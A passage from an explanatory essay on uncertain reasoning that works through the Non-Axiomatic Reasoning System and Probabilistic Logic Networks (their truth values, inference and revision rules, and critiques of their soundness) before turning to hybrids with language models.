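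Keeping track of the amount of evidence therefore does not require a new kind of logic. Hoveyda and colleagues suggest replacing OrLog's single scores with ranges of possible values in this way. But each unknown share adds another quantity to sum over, and the calculation already takes a lot of computation. NARS and PLN avoid this sum by storing two numbers with each statement and combining them one rule at a time.

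## How does the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System weigh evidence?

Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) for a machine that never has enough information or time. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment under those conditions. *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (Wang, 2012) specifies the conditions: the machine has fixed memory and processing speed, questions can arrive at any moment and may need a quick answer, and new input can have any content, even if it contradicts earlier input.

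An ordinary logic starts from axioms, statements that nothing later can overturn. Wang argues that a machine in this position can't treat any statement about the world as an axiom, because new evidence may count against it. NARS instead stores beliefs that summarise its past input, and later input can always change them. Only the inference rules stay fixed. As Wang explains, people design those rules and the system learns its beliefs. NARS therefore has the built-in derivation rules that he says language models lack.

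### Counting evidence

The simplest belief is an inheritance statement, such as "swan → bird", which means that swans are a kind of bird. Evidence for such a statement can come from examples or from properties. For "bird → flyer", kinds of bird that fly are positive evidence and kinds that don't are negative evidence. For "penguin → bird", the typical properties of birds also count as evidence. Penguins have feathers, which is positive evidence, but they don't fly, which is negative evidence. NARS adds the evidence from examples and properties together.

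If n is the total amount of evidence and n⁺ is the positive part, the belief's two numbers are:

frequency f = n⁺ / n

confidence c = n / (n + k)

The constant k is usually 1 in Wang's book, and I use that value unless I say otherwise. The confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91, for the 9 of 10 herons that ate fish, and about 0.999 for the 900 of 1,000 egrets.

Wang describes k as a horizon, an amount of future evidence to weigh against past evidence. One more heron would move the frequency to 9/11 (0.82) or 10/11 (0.91). These values differ by 1/11, which is 1 minus the confidence. Confidence therefore measures how hard it is for new evidence to move the frequency. *Measurements of Uncertainty*, from Wang's course notes at Temple University, states that high confidence does not bring the frequency closer to a true probability. A system whose only evidence came from 99 penguins would hold that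 birds don't fly with a confidence of 0.99.

Confidence never reaches 1, because that would take infinite evidence. People rarely attach numbers to what they say, so NARS gives a plain input statement a default frequency of 1.0 and confidence of 0.9, as though nine observations had all supported it. I write such a pair as (1.0, 0.9).

### Drawing conclusions

In NARS, two beliefs that share a term can produce a third. These are the rules in Wang's book for the three forms of inference:

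| Rule | Premise 1 (f₁, c₁) | Premise 2 (f₂, c₂) | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | bird → flyer | swan → bird | swan → flyer | f₁f₂ | f₁f₂c₁c₂ |
| Induction | swan → flyer | swan → bird | bird → flyer | f₁ | f₂c₁c₂ / (f₂c₁c₂ + k) |
| Abduction | bird → flyer | swan → flyer | swan → bird | f₂ | f₁c₁c₂ / (f₁c₁c₂ + k) |

Suppose NARS stores "swan → bird" at (1.0, 0.9) and "bird → flyer" at (0.9, 0.9). Deduction gives "swan → flyer" a frequency of 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. That confidence corresponds to about 2.7 observations, compared with nine for each premise.

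The frequencies appear in the confidence formula because this rule can only support positive conclusions. For example, birds are animals and tigers are not birds, but it does not follow that tigers are not animals. The frequency of "tiger → bird" is 0, so the conclusion "tiger → animal" gets a confidence of 0 and NARS discards it.

Confidence falls with every deductive step. Two premises with default values give a conclusion with confidence 0.81. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026), which describes a more readable programming language for NARS, reports this value for "robin → animal" from a current NARS engine. Seven default premises in a chain give 0.48, less than the 0.5 that a single direct observation would give, and twenty give 0.12. To have NARS follow a long proof from reliable premises, a user would have to enter them with much higher confidence. Twenty premises at 0.999 each still give 0.98.

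In induction, if swans are birds and swans fly, the kind "swan" counts as one piece of evidence that birds fly. If both premises are fully positive with confidence 0.9, the evidence shrinks to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a piece, and the conclusion's confidence is 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45. A single induction can never give a confidence above 0.5, however well established its premises are and however many swans there are, because "swan" counts only once.

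Abduction works the same way with shared properties. Birds and crocodiles both lay eggs, so NARS concludes "crocodile → bird" at (1.0, 0.45), which means only that one property fits. Birds have feathers and crocodiles don't, which gives the same statement at (0.0, 0.45), and NARS then has to combine the two truth values.

### Combining and choosing

The revision rule pools evidence from separate sources. It converts each confidence back to an amount of evidence, n = kc / (1 − c), adds up the positive amounts and the totals, and calculates a new frequency and confidence from the sums. Two inductions that each contribute 0.81 pieces of evidence give a total of 1.62, so the pooled confidence is 1.62/2.62, or 0.62. For the crocodile, the positive and negative evidence are equal, so the result is (0.5, 0.62).

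*Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang 2013, written in 1993) works through a longer case with k = 2. A user tells NARS that about 90% of doves fly, that about 90% of swans fly, that penguins don't, and that all three are birds. The table shows how "bird → flyer" changes, alongside my figures for k = 1.

| Evidence so far | Frequency | Confidence, k = 1 | Confidence, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
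| Doves | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Doves and swans | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Doves, swans and penguins | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Evidence from penguins lowers the belief's frequency but raises its confidence, because any further evidence makes the belief more stable. The order of the evidence does not affect this result. Each species counts as one case, and the system has evidence from only three, so the 0.6 is not an estimate of how many birds fly.

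NARS also needs a way to choose between rival answers. When it has two answers to a yes-or-no question and can't pool them, it returns the one with higher confidence. For a question such as "what is a bird?", it compares different terms by a third number, the expectation:

e = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5

If the candidates are "robin" at (1.0, 0.8) and "penguin" at (0.9, 0.9), their expectations are 0.90 and 0.86, so NARS answers "robin". An expectation near 0.5 can mean the evidence is balanced or that there is hardly any, so NARS uses expectation only to choose between answers and keeps the two original numbers in memory.

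### Avoiding double counting

Pooling is valid only if the pieces of evidence being pooled don't overlap. If NARS counted the conclusion of one induction ten times, confidence in that conclusion would rise from 0.45 to 0.89 without any new evidence.

To prevent this, each belief has a list of the input statements it came from. In Brady's example, the answer "robin → animal" has the list [2,1], which refers to the two statements the user entered. NARS combines two beliefs only if their lists have nothing in common. If the lists overlap, it keeps both beliefs and prefers the one with higher confidence. The same restriction applies to deduction, induction and abduction, which rules out circular arguments.

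Temple University's *Inference Rules*, also from Wang's course, includes a short run on three statements that can't all be fully true. I have replaced the letters in it with words:

| Statement | As entered | After inference |
|---|---|---|
| dolphin → fish | (1.0, 0.60) | (0.86, 0.64) |
| fish → egg-layer | (1.0, 0.30) | (0.47, 0.48) |
| dolphin → egg-layer | (0.0, 0.80) | (0.05, 0.81) |

Any two of the statements are evidence about the third. For example, if fish lay eggs and dolphins don't, that counts against dolphins being fish. NARS revises all three, and the statement with the least support changes most. Here that is the wrong statement, because the mistake is that dolphins are fish, but the numbers the user entered didn't reflect that. Each revised belief lists all three inputs as its sources, so NARS can't combine the revised beliefs with one another and the adjustment stops.

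In NARS, unlike in classical logic, a contradiction affects only beliefs that share a term with it, directly or through a chain of other beliefs. A contradiction about dolphins therefore does not affect a belief about water unless other beliefs connect the two.

The protection is incomplete because the lists have a maximum length, so NARS eventually drops old entries and can count very distant evidence twice. Wang accepts this as a consequence of limited memory. I think a more serious gap is that the lists identify inputs but can't show whether they are independent. If the same statement arrives ten times, NARS treats each arrival as a separate source, and ten default entries give a confidence of 0.99. Ten websites that copied one false report would have the same effect, so someone building a hybrid system would have to detect the copying before the statements reached NARS.

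### Working with limited time

A Prolog interpreter searches for a proof until it finds one or runs out of possibilities. NARS can't search this way, because new questions may arrive at any moment. It divides its time among all the questions and new statements, which Wang calls tasks. At any given time it may or may not have an answer to a question, and it may find a better one later.

The memory contains one concept for every term that is still in use. The concept "bird" stores the beliefs and tasks that mention birds. Every concept, belief and task has a priority between 0 and 1, and the system repeats the same short cycle:

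1. It picks a concept at random, with high-priority concepts more likely to be picked.
2. It picks a task from that concept in the same way.
3. It picks a belief from the concept, provided that the belief and the task have no sources in common.
4. It applies every inference rule that fits the pair.
5. It puts everything back with adjusted priorities.
6. It stores the conclusions as new tasks.

Suppose the question is whether swans fly, and the concept "swan" contains the belief "swan → bird". The system combines the two to form a new question, whether birds fly. It sends that question to the concept "bird", where it raises the priority of what the system has stored about birds flying. When a later cycle picks "swan → bird" and "bird → flyer" together, the system deduces the answer.

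Each cycle takes about the same time however large the memory is. Priorities fade unless something renews them, and a belief's priority rises when it helps to answer a question. When a store is full, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority. It can therefore lose a belief it later needs and miss a conclusion that its beliefs support.

Any result therefore depends partly on the number of cycles. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, ran 20 cycles before putting each question to their NARS engine. Brady warns that whether a plan of several steps succeeds can depend on the number of cycles, the priorities and the threshold for acting.

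The full logic has nine layers and covers more than categories. A statement can be part of another statement, as in "Ann doubts that every swan is white", and variables play roughly the roles of "every" and "some". Goertzel finds these features lacking in Bayesian networks and Markov logic networks. Other layers deal with time, actions and goals. In one of Brady's examples, the engine twice receives a sequence in which it sees food, grabs and then has food. It forms a rule from this, and when it next sees food and has the goal of having food, it grabs. Two cases are enough because NARS doesn't require certainty before it acts.

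### Wang's case against a single probability

Wang has argued since 1993 that such a system can't be built on probability theory, which most researchers would use. A Bayesian system starts with prior probabilities for a fixed set of statements. When it learns that one statement is true, it recalculates the probabilities of the others given that fact, which is called conditioning. The designer can use any knowledge to set the priors, including statistics and rough estimates, but after that the system can learn only yes-or-no facts that are already in its set and have a prior probability above zero.

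A designer could use a survey of 200 gulls to set the prior for "birds fly", but the finished system could not take in the same survey a week later unless someone had planned for it. Jeffrey's rule, an older method, does accept uncertain evidence, such as a report that the probability of rain is now 0.7. But 0.7 then replaces the previous estimate, however well supported that was. Wang wants the system to combine the two. If the old estimate is based on 1,000 cases and the new one on four, the result should stay close to the old one. That requires knowing how many cases each estimate is based on, which a probability alone doesn't record.

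Wang (2011) concludes that every belief in an open system needs at least two numbers, and he made the same case against one probability per belief in *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004). I think this is right about systems that store one probability per statement. His argument is much weaker against a probabilistic program that treats the share of birds that fly as unknown, because such a program also tracks the amount of evidence. Wang considered a version of this reply in 1993 and objected that if n tests all give the same result, the standard deviation is zero whatever n is, so it can't measure the amount of evidence. That is true of the standard deviation of the results, but the relevant measure is the uncertainty about the share itself, which shrinks as n grows. If every share is equally likely beforehand, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.08 after 10 successes in 10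 tests and 0.001 after 1,000 in 1,000.

Wang also declines to use priors because they are assumptions about an environment that the system hasn't seen. A frequency may never settle at any limit, so he refuses to call it a probability or even an estimate of one. Yet his own arithmetic comes very close to using a prior. In terms of evidence, the expectation is:

e = (n⁺ + k/2) / (n + k)

With k = 2 this is (n⁺ + 1) / (n + 2), the same formula that a probabilistic program gives when every share is equally likely beforehand. For any k, it is what a Bayesian would calculate starting with k imaginary observations, half of them favourable. Wang notes the match with the older rule and says his version differs because it assumes only insufficient knowledge and resources. But he derives it by treating every value in the near-future range as equally probable, which looks to me like a prior.

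His position is stronger on openness. Someone must decide in advance which unknown quantities a probabilistic program contains, whereas NARS can accept a statement about a new term and start collecting evidence at once.

### Do the numbers have to fit together?

The standard objection is that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Carnegie Mellon University's *Belief Revision* summarises the usual argument that anyone who changes their beliefs other than by conditioning is open to a Dutch book. NARS doesn't meet this requirement, because it can hold two different frequencies for one statement, each from different evidence, until it happens to compare them.

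Wang admits that such a system may face a sure loss, but replies that the argument shows why consistency is desirable, not that a system with limited time can achieve it. To keep all its probabilities consistent, a system would have to base them on the same evidence and recalculate them all whenever new evidence came in. The blog post *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory* (digikar99, 2025) describes the underlying difference: a probability rates a possibility against its alternatives, while NARS rates each belief independently.

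That defence covers conflicts that the system has had no time to resolve, but not poor results from the rules themselves. Suppose NARS holds the beliefs "penguin → bird" at (1.0, 0.9), "bird → flyer" at (0.9, 0.9), and, because penguins don't fly, "penguin → flyer" at (0.0, 0.9). Deduction from the first two gives "penguin → flyer" at (0.9, 0.729). Because this conclusion and the direct evidence have separate sources, revision pools them into (0.21, 0.92). The general belief about birds has raised the frequency for penguins from 0 to 0.21, whereas a person would ignore that belief when judging penguins. Answer set programming gets this right if someone has listed the exception. In NARS, more direct evidence shrinks the error but never removes it. With a confidence of 0.99 for the direct evidence, the frequency is still 0.02.

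The formulas also rest on choices that Wang made for simplicity. He first works out how the conclusion should depend on the premises when every value is 0 or 1, then extends this to values in between by using multiplication for "and". Probability theory multiplies in the same way when events are independent. Goertzel suspects that NARS relies on hidden assumptions of this kind. The penguin example supports this, because multiplying the two frequencies makes sense only if penguins fly about as often as other birds.

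### A convention and an order

The theory sets only a lower limit of 1 on k, which Wang needs so that direct conclusions rank above indirect ones. He calls k a "personality parameter". Suppose one answer has been right in 19 of 20 tests and another in all n of its tests. The second answer ranks equal to the first at n = 6 if k = 1, and at n = 9 if k = 2, so a larger k makes the system more cautious. A larger k also gives induction and abduction less weight relative to deduction, whose formula doesn't contain k.

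Wang says that no value of k is best without assumptions about the future, and that people differ in the same way. This is a fair answer, because every method of learning from few cases needs such a choice, but it means that a confidence of 0.7 has no fixed meaning outside one system. It is not a 70% chance, and it is not comparable with a confidence from a system that uses a different k.

The order of processing also affects results. If NARS is given "swan → bird" at (1.0, 0.9), "bird → flyer" at (0.9, 0.9) and "flyer → light thing" at (0.8, 0.9), it can conclude that swans are light by two routes, both giving a frequency of 0.72. The confidence is 0.47 if NARS first concludes that swans fly, and 0.38 if it first concludes that birds are light. When both routes finish, NARS keeps the conclusion with the higher confidence, but there may be time for only one. In a large system, the answer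 to a question also depends on which other questions share the processing time.

Wang regards this as normal for anything that adapts. He says that NARS has no fixed procedure for answering a question and that nobody can expect to repeat the exact circumstances of an earlier answer, although the system's whole history is still an ordinary computation. He also says that people should judge the project by its general ability to learn rather than by how well it solves practical problems. That standard may suit a theory of intelligence, but a NARS component meant to make a language model's reasoning more reliable has to be judged by its answers. A hospital that asked it the same question twice, for example, would want the same answer.

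Even with unlimited time, deduction in NARS leaves out information that a probabilistic calculation would need. Suppose half the visitors to a nature reserve are members, and 90% of members own binoculars, both with confidence 0.9. NARS gives "visitor → binocular owner" a frequency of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.36. The real share of owners among visitors could be anything from 45%, if no other visitor owns binoculars, to 95%, if all of them do. NARS returns the lowest possible value with low confidence because it has no number for how common binoculars are. PLN attaches such numbers, called term probabilities, to its concepts.

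## How do Probabilistic Logic Networks calculate, and are they sound?

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) began as a collaboration between Goertzel and Wang on a version of NARS based on probability theory, but the two designs later diverged. *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, describes a system that still attaches a strength and a confidence to each statement, but the strength is an estimated probability. "Visitor → member" with strength 0.6 means that 60% of visitors are members. PLN also gives each concept a term probability, the probability that a random object in the context falls under it.

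The designers of Probabilistic Logic Networks chose probability because of a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any measure of plausibility meeting a few common-sense conditions can be rescaled into probability. They concede that no machine with limited resources can fully meet these conditions, and they leave it to later work to argue that nearly meeting them is enough.

A rule of exact logic is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The comparable question for PLN is whether correct probabilities for the premises give a correct probability for the conclusion.

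### Deduction

Suppose that 20% of the adults in a town are members of a nature reserve and 30% own binoculars. Among the reserve's visitors, 60% are members, and 70% of members own binoculars. What share of visitors own binoculars? Call visitors A, members B and binocular owners C, and write sAB for the strength of "A → B" and sB for the term probability of B. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the visitors into members and non-members. By the law of total probability, the share of owners among visitors is 0.6 times the share among visiting members, plus 0.4 times the share among other visitors.
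2. Assume that visiting members own binoculars as often as members in general, and that other visitors own them as often as non-members in general. The share among visiting members is then 0.7.
3. Work out the share among non-members. Members with binoculars are 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% of all adults, so non-members with binoculars are the remaining 16%. Non-members are 80% of adults, so 0.16 / 0.8 = 20% of them own binoculars.
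4. Put the parts together: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

As a formula:

sAC = sAB · sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB · sBC) / (1 − sB)

From the same two rules NARS would return a frequency of 0.42, which counts only the visitors who are members.

Everything here except step 2 is exact. Step 2 assumes that A and C are independent both within B and outside it, so that once we know whether someone is a member, knowing whether they visit the reserve tells us nothing more about whether they own binoculars. Without that assumption, if 30% of the town's adults visit, the premises allow any share of owners from 40% to 87%. A small example in the book also shows that the premises don't determine the conclusion. B has two members, one of which is in A and one of which, possibly the same one, is in C, so both premises have strength 0.5. "A → C" has strength 1 if A and C have exactly the same members, and 0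 if they have none in common.

Goertzel and colleagues prove that their formula gives the average over all the sets that fit the premises, counting every arrangement equally. That makes it a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing else. But real categories are not random collections. People who visit nature reserves and people who own binoculars are often the same birdwatchers, whether or not they are members. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge in their book that the formula will usually give too low a strength when A and C are coherent categories known to overlap.

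Their alternative, which they call concept geometry, treats categories as simple shapes. Imagine two arcs of lengths x and y placed at random on a circle of circumference 1. Over all placements, they overlap by xy on average. They meet in a share x + y of the placements, or in all of them if x + y is more than 1. If we already know that they meet, the average overlap is therefore xy / min(1, x + y). In its short form, the deduction rule puts the two strengths in place of x and y:

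sAC = sAB · sBC / min(1, sAB + sBC)

Strengths of 0.3 and 0.4 then give 0.17 instead of 0.12. This corrects for overlap, but it replaces one assumption about categories with another.

The independence formula also needs numbers that are consistent with each other. If only 10% of the town's adults owned binoculars, members with binoculars could not make up 14% of the town's adults, and step 3 would give non-members a share of −5%. A system that collects its numbers from different sources will often have this problem. Small errors can also grow when B is very common. With sB = 0.9 and sAB and sBC as before, raising sC from 0.65 to 0.70 raises the conclusion from 0.50 to 0.70. The book has a chapter on how its formulas magnify errors.

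### Induction and abduction

PLN builds induction and abduction out of deduction and Bayes' rule, which turns a conditional probability around:

sAB = sBA · sB / sA

Suppose that in another town the reserve has surveyed only its members. It found that 60% of them visit and 70% own binoculars. As before, 20% of adults are members and 30% own binoculars, and 30% of adults visit. Members who visit are 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of adults, so they make up 0.12 / 0.3 = 40% of visitors. Deduction then gives the share of owners among visitors as 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. In one formula:

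sAC = (sBA · sB / sA) · sBC + (1 − sBA · sB / sA)(sC − sB · sBC) / (1 − sB)

This is the induction formula in the book. The version in Goertzel's 2024 comparison of PLN and NARS gives 0.33 for the same numbers. It puts non-members at 27% of visitors instead of 60%, so members and non-members add up to only 67%. The book also contains an error. It prints the general form of Bayes' rule with A and B exchanged, although its induction formula uses the right form. Anyone programming PLN from either text should rederive the formulas.

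Abduction reverses the other premise. Suppose that 60% of the animals in a zoo lay eggs, 30% are birds, and all the birds and crocodiles lay eggs. By Bayes' rule, half of the egg-layers are birds (0.3 / 0.6), so PLN gives "crocodile → bird" a strength of 0.5. NARS, which doesn't use term probabilities, gives the statement a frequency of 1.0 and a low confidence. No crocodile is a bird, so both systems are wrong, but 0.5 is the right estimate if all we know about an animal in this zoo is that it lays eggs.

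PLN can also record that two categories share properties when they share no members. In the book's example, the strength of "whale → fish" is 0 by membership and 0.7 by shared properties. PLN's general-purpose link combines the two with "or", so it would give "whale → fish" a strength of about 0.7. Goertzel and colleagues argue that people habitually mix membership with shared properties, but grant that probability theory doesn't require this. The combined strength doesn't estimate the fraction of whales that are fish, so a program that treats it as a probability will make mistakes.

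### Where term probabilities come from

Term probabilities depend on context. Goertzel's example is that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life, but far less probable in cosmic physics. He says it generally makes no sense to do a PLN inference without defining the context, and that the system will have to infer most term probabilities because nobody has observed them directly.

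The choice of context changes the answer. If the first reserve's statistician counted the whole region instead of the town, members might be 2% of adults and binocular owners 10%. The visitors are the same people, 60% of them members, but the estimated share who own binoculars falls from 50% to about 46% because step 3 now uses a different group of non-members.

The book gives a way to choose the size of the context from data, which is to find the size that makes the independence assumption exactly right in cases where someone has counted how often three things occur together. Goertzel and colleagues tried this on newspaper articles, where a word's term probability was the share of sentences containing it. From a few hundred word triples, they estimated the number of sentences to within 20,000 of the true figure, about 650,000. This is modest evidence that the assumption about cases outside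 B holds on average for words in newspapers, but it doesn't show how far wrong the assumption can be for a particular triple.

### Confidence

At its simplest, PLN calculates confidence with the same formula as NARS. To combine two estimates of the same statement, PLN averages their strengths, weighted by evidence. If a sample of 10 herons gives a strength of 0.9 and another of 30 gives 0.5, the combined strength is 0.6. The total evidence is 40 if the samples are separate. If they overlap, PLN can subtract part or all of the smaller sample, so the total could be as low as 30. NARS does not merge beliefs that share a source. PLN's method is more flexible, but someone has to specify how much the samples overlap.

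Averaging conflicting evidence is sometimes wrong. If a museum's website lists it as open on Mondays and the notice on its door lists it as closed, one of them is mistaken, and a strength of 0.5 describes neither possibility. In the book, the system can therefore keep both versions, or merge them without adding up the evidence.

The form of truth value that PLN uses by default is an interval. The interval from 0.7 to 0.9, with a credibility of 0.9 and a lookahead of 10, means that the system gives a 90% probability that its estimate will lie between 0.7 and 0.9 after ten more observations. To pass intervals through a rule, PLN does the following:

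1. It draws many possible probabilities for each premise, spread out as the premise's interval implies.
2. It applies the rule's formula to each combination.
3. It reports the range that contains the required share of the results.

In a joke example from the book, "American → human" has the interval 0.70 to 0.90 and "human → silly" has 0.40 to 0.45. With suitable term probabilities, PLN's deduction rule gives "American → silly" the interval 0.37 to 0.46.

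Goertzel and colleagues then extend the example to show how circular reasoning can distort a belief. They reverse "human → silly", combine it with the new conclusion to get a second estimate of "American → human", and merge that with the original. After a few rounds, the interval for "American → human" has dropped to roughly 0.43 to 0.56, although the system has received no new evidence. To prevent such circles, PLN lists the sources of each belief, an idea borrowed from NARS. The lists hold only 10 or 20 entries, so long circles can still occur.

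### "Every", "some" and "almost all"

ProbLog calculates "every heron eats fish" by multiplying over a list of herons, but PLN doesn't need the list. It starts with an uncertain probability that a heron eats fish and a tolerance that someone sets, such as 0.1. With that tolerance, PLN counts any probability above 0.9 as close enough to 1, and estimates by sampling how likely the true distribution is to lie almost entirely above 0.9. "Some heron eats fish" means that not every heron fails to eat fish, so PLN calculates it the same way.

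This method extends easily to vaguer words. The book suggests 0.9 to 0.99 for "almost all" and 0.05 to 0.1 for "a few". In one example, a beautiful thing brings happiness with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. PLN gives "almost all beautiful things bring happiness" an interval of only 0.04 to 0.37, which is sensible because the share of beautiful things that bring happiness may well be below 0.9.

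The tolerance can make PLN give different answers to equivalent statements. In exact logic, "it is raining, and some heron is fishing" is equivalent to "there is some heron such that it is raining and the heron is fishing". Goertzel and colleagues report a case in which PLN gives the first form 0.23 to 0.29 and the second 0.00 to 0.05. The two parts of the statement had probabilities of about 0.46 and 0.72, and the tolerance was 0.5, so PLN treated anything below 0.5 as essentially zero. In the second form, PLN multiplies the probabilities before applying the tolerance, and the result, about 0.33, is below 0.5. In the first form, it applies the tolerance to 0.72 alone. When both probabilities are close to 1, the two forms agree to about three decimal places. For middling probabilities, though, PLN's answer can depend on the wording of the question, which would not happen with a sound rule.

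### Do PLN and NARS agree?

In a 2024 paper, Goertzel finds that when term probabilities are very uncertain, the two systems often agree on what he calls the "power" of a statement, which is its strength multiplied by its confidence. If this finding held up, the choice between the two systems would matter less than their designers' arguments suggest.

His deduction example has premises with strengths 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences 0.8 and 0.9. With term probabilities unknown, he drops the second half of PLN's formula, which leaves a strength of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the power is 0.3024. For NARS he uses these rules:

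f = f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

c = c₁c₂(f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂)

They give a frequency of 0.477 and a confidence of 0.634, whose product is also 0.3024. The match is exact for any numbers, because the bracketed expression cancels and leaves f₁f₂c₁c₂.

These are older NARS rules, however. For the same premises, the later deduction rule in Wang's *Non-Axiomatic Logic* gives a frequency of 0.42 and a confidence of 0.3024, so the power is 0.127, less than half of PLN's.

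The induction example uses the same four numbers and gives a power of 0.3024 for PLN and 0.3014 for NARS. The NARS confidence is x / (x + k), where x = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504. The two systems agree only if x + k is close to 1, which it is here because Goertzel set k to 0.5. With the usual k = 1, the NARS power is 0.20. In his abduction example x is only 0.21, so the results differ even with k = 0.5.

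| Inference | PLN | NARS in Goertzel's paper | NARS with Wang's later deduction rule and k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

Goertzel also reports that PLN's concept-geometry rule gives a power of 0.2323, lower than NARS gives, and wonders whether NARS lacks a counterpart to the idea. But he divided by 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, and the rule caps the divisor at 1, so the power should be 0.3024 again. Because the divisor never exceeds 1, the rule never gives a lower strength than simple multiplication.

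The simplified PLN formula is doubtful too. Dropping its second half means assuming that no non-member owns binoculars. If we know nothing about non-members, 0 is a poor guess for that probability, and guessing one half instead would raise the strength from 0.42 to 0.62. Goertzel argues that this half is so uncertain that its contribution becomes negligible once confidence is taken into account, but uncertainty about that probability is a reason to lower the confidence, not to set the probability to zero.

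Agreement on power would not mean much in any case, because power is the product of strength and confidence, and very different statements can have the same product. A statement with strength 0 and confidence 0.9 has a power of 0, as does a statement about which nothing is known. Goertzel equates power with what NARS calls expectation, but Wang's formula for expectation gives those two cases 0.05 and 0.5. In an example from the book, an early application of PLN combined statements that a program had extracted from two medical abstracts about bone loss. One method of calculation gave the combined statement a strength of 1 and a confidence of 0.07, and a newer one gave 0.21 and 0.36. The products are almost equal, at 0.07 and 0.08, but a doctor would interpret the two results very differently.

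Goertzel says the agreement ends when term probabilities are well known, as in the crocodile example, because PLN's induction and abduction then depend heavily on Bayes' rule. He lists large simulations and comparisons on practical problems as future work.

### Pearl's objection

The standard objection to systems that calculate one rule at a time comes from *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop Bayesian networks. In exact logic, "if P then Q" together with P yields Q, whatever else is in the knowledge base and however P was established, so a solver can work through a problem one rule at a time. Probabilities don't allow this, because a 90% chance of Q given P is the right figure only when P is all we know that bears on Q.

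Suppose that all penguins are birds and 90% of birds fly. Then sAB is 1, the second term of PLN's deduction formula is zero, and the conclusion is that 90% of penguins fly. The premises are true and the arithmetic is right, but the independence assumption wrongly implies that a penguin is as likely to fly as any other bird.

The objection also applies when no exceptional species is involved. In the burglar alarm example, an earthquake has probability 0.2 and always sets off the alarm, and 36% of alarms involve a burglary. PLN deduces from "earthquake → alarm" at 1 and "alarm → burglary" at 0.36 that there is a burglary on 36% of nights with an earthquake. The correct figure is 10%, because the earthquake sets off the alarm whether or not there is a burglary, but the rule still counts the alarm as evidence of one. The concept-geometry rule makes the same mistake. ProbLog and Bayesian networks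 get 10% from the same information, because they use all the facts together.

### Replies to Pearl

PLN's defenders can answer that direct evidence corrects such conclusions. Observations of penguins have more evidence behind them than a deduction from birds in general, so they should count for more. Where there are no such observations, 90% is a fair estimate. Cassowaries can't fly, but someone who knows only that a cassowary is a bird has good reason to expect it to.

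How well this works depends on whether the system merges the two estimates or chooses between them. If both premises and the direct belief that penguins don't fly have a confidence of 0.9, then with k = 1 the deduction is worth about 4.3 observations and the direct belief 9, so merging them gives 0.29 for "penguins fly". NARS gave 0.21 in the same situation. If the direct belief has a confidence of 0.99, PLN's figure falls to 0.04. If the system instead chooses the better-supported estimate, it gets the right answer, 0. Either way, it must have the direct evidence and find it before acting on the deduction.

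PLN can also use known dependencies. Given the probability that an earthquake, an alarm and a burglary all occur on the same night (0.02), it can use that instead of assuming independence. It then gets the correct answer, 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. But a thousand concepts form about 166 million triples, so nobody can supply a probability for each, and PLN does not indicate which triples matter.

Goertzel's insistence on explicit contexts also answers the objection, because restricting a rule to the right context amounts to taking the other evidence into account. Within the context "nights with an earthquake", the strength of "alarm → burglary" is 0.1, and PLN would reason correctly from there. Likewise, a rule that birds fly, learned in the context of a garden, would not apply to penguins. Choosing the context is difficult, however, since a system has to know that earthquakes matter before it can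 restrict itself to nights with earthquakes. Goertzel and colleagues also say that doing all reasoning in specific contexts takes a lot of computation because there are so many, so they use default term probabilities.

The strongest argument for PLN is that it needs little computation. Exact probabilistic inference can become impractical when many lines of reasoning share facts, whereas one PLN deduction takes a few multiplications and a division, regardless of the size of the knowledge base. Goertzel and colleagues want PLN to handle billions of premises. Goertzel also says that Bayesian networks make independence assumptions that are often as crude as PLN's.

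The designer of a Bayesian network decides where to assume independence and can add an arrow between two causes that are correlated, whereas PLN's basic rule assumes independence at every step.

Reaching an answer can take a lot of computation even when each step takes little. PLN's rules determine which conclusions the system may draw, but not which to draw first. Goertzel and colleagues call this choice by far the most difficult part of building a PLN system, because the number of possible lines of inference grows unacceptably fast. Their software prunes the search with methods from outside probability theory.

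Simulation is another alternative to PLN, besides exact inference. In the alarm example, simulating ten thousand nights would put the probability of a burglary during an earthquake close to 10%. Repeating PLN's deduction ten thousand times would still give 36%, unless PLN had other evidence to correct the result.

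## Have hybrids of language models with NARS or PLN worked?

Several working programs combine a language model with NARS, and Goertzel's team has built an agent that adds a symbolic memory and some of NARS's logic to a language model. The developers have published code, demonstrations and a benchmark, but hardly any scores. None of them has reported a comparison with a strong reasoning model of 2026, so there is little evidence that these hybrids reason better than a language model alone.

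### How the work is divided

In the usual design, the language model handles the language and the uncertain logic handles the inference:

1. The language model turns each sentence into a formal statement with a strength and a confidence.
2. The reasoner stores the statement, combines it with others that share a term, and revises earlier conclusions.
3. When the user asks something, the language model translates the question and the reasoner looks for the best-supported answer.
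4. The language model puts the answer into words.

Suppose a text says that ferries from the north pier usually carry bicycles and that the *Alma* is one of those ferries. In Narsese, the formal language of NARS, the language model could write:

```
<north_pier_ferry --> bicycle_carrier>. {0.9 0.9}
<{Alma} --> north_pier_ferry>. {1.0 0.9}
<{Alma} --> bicycle_carrier>?
```

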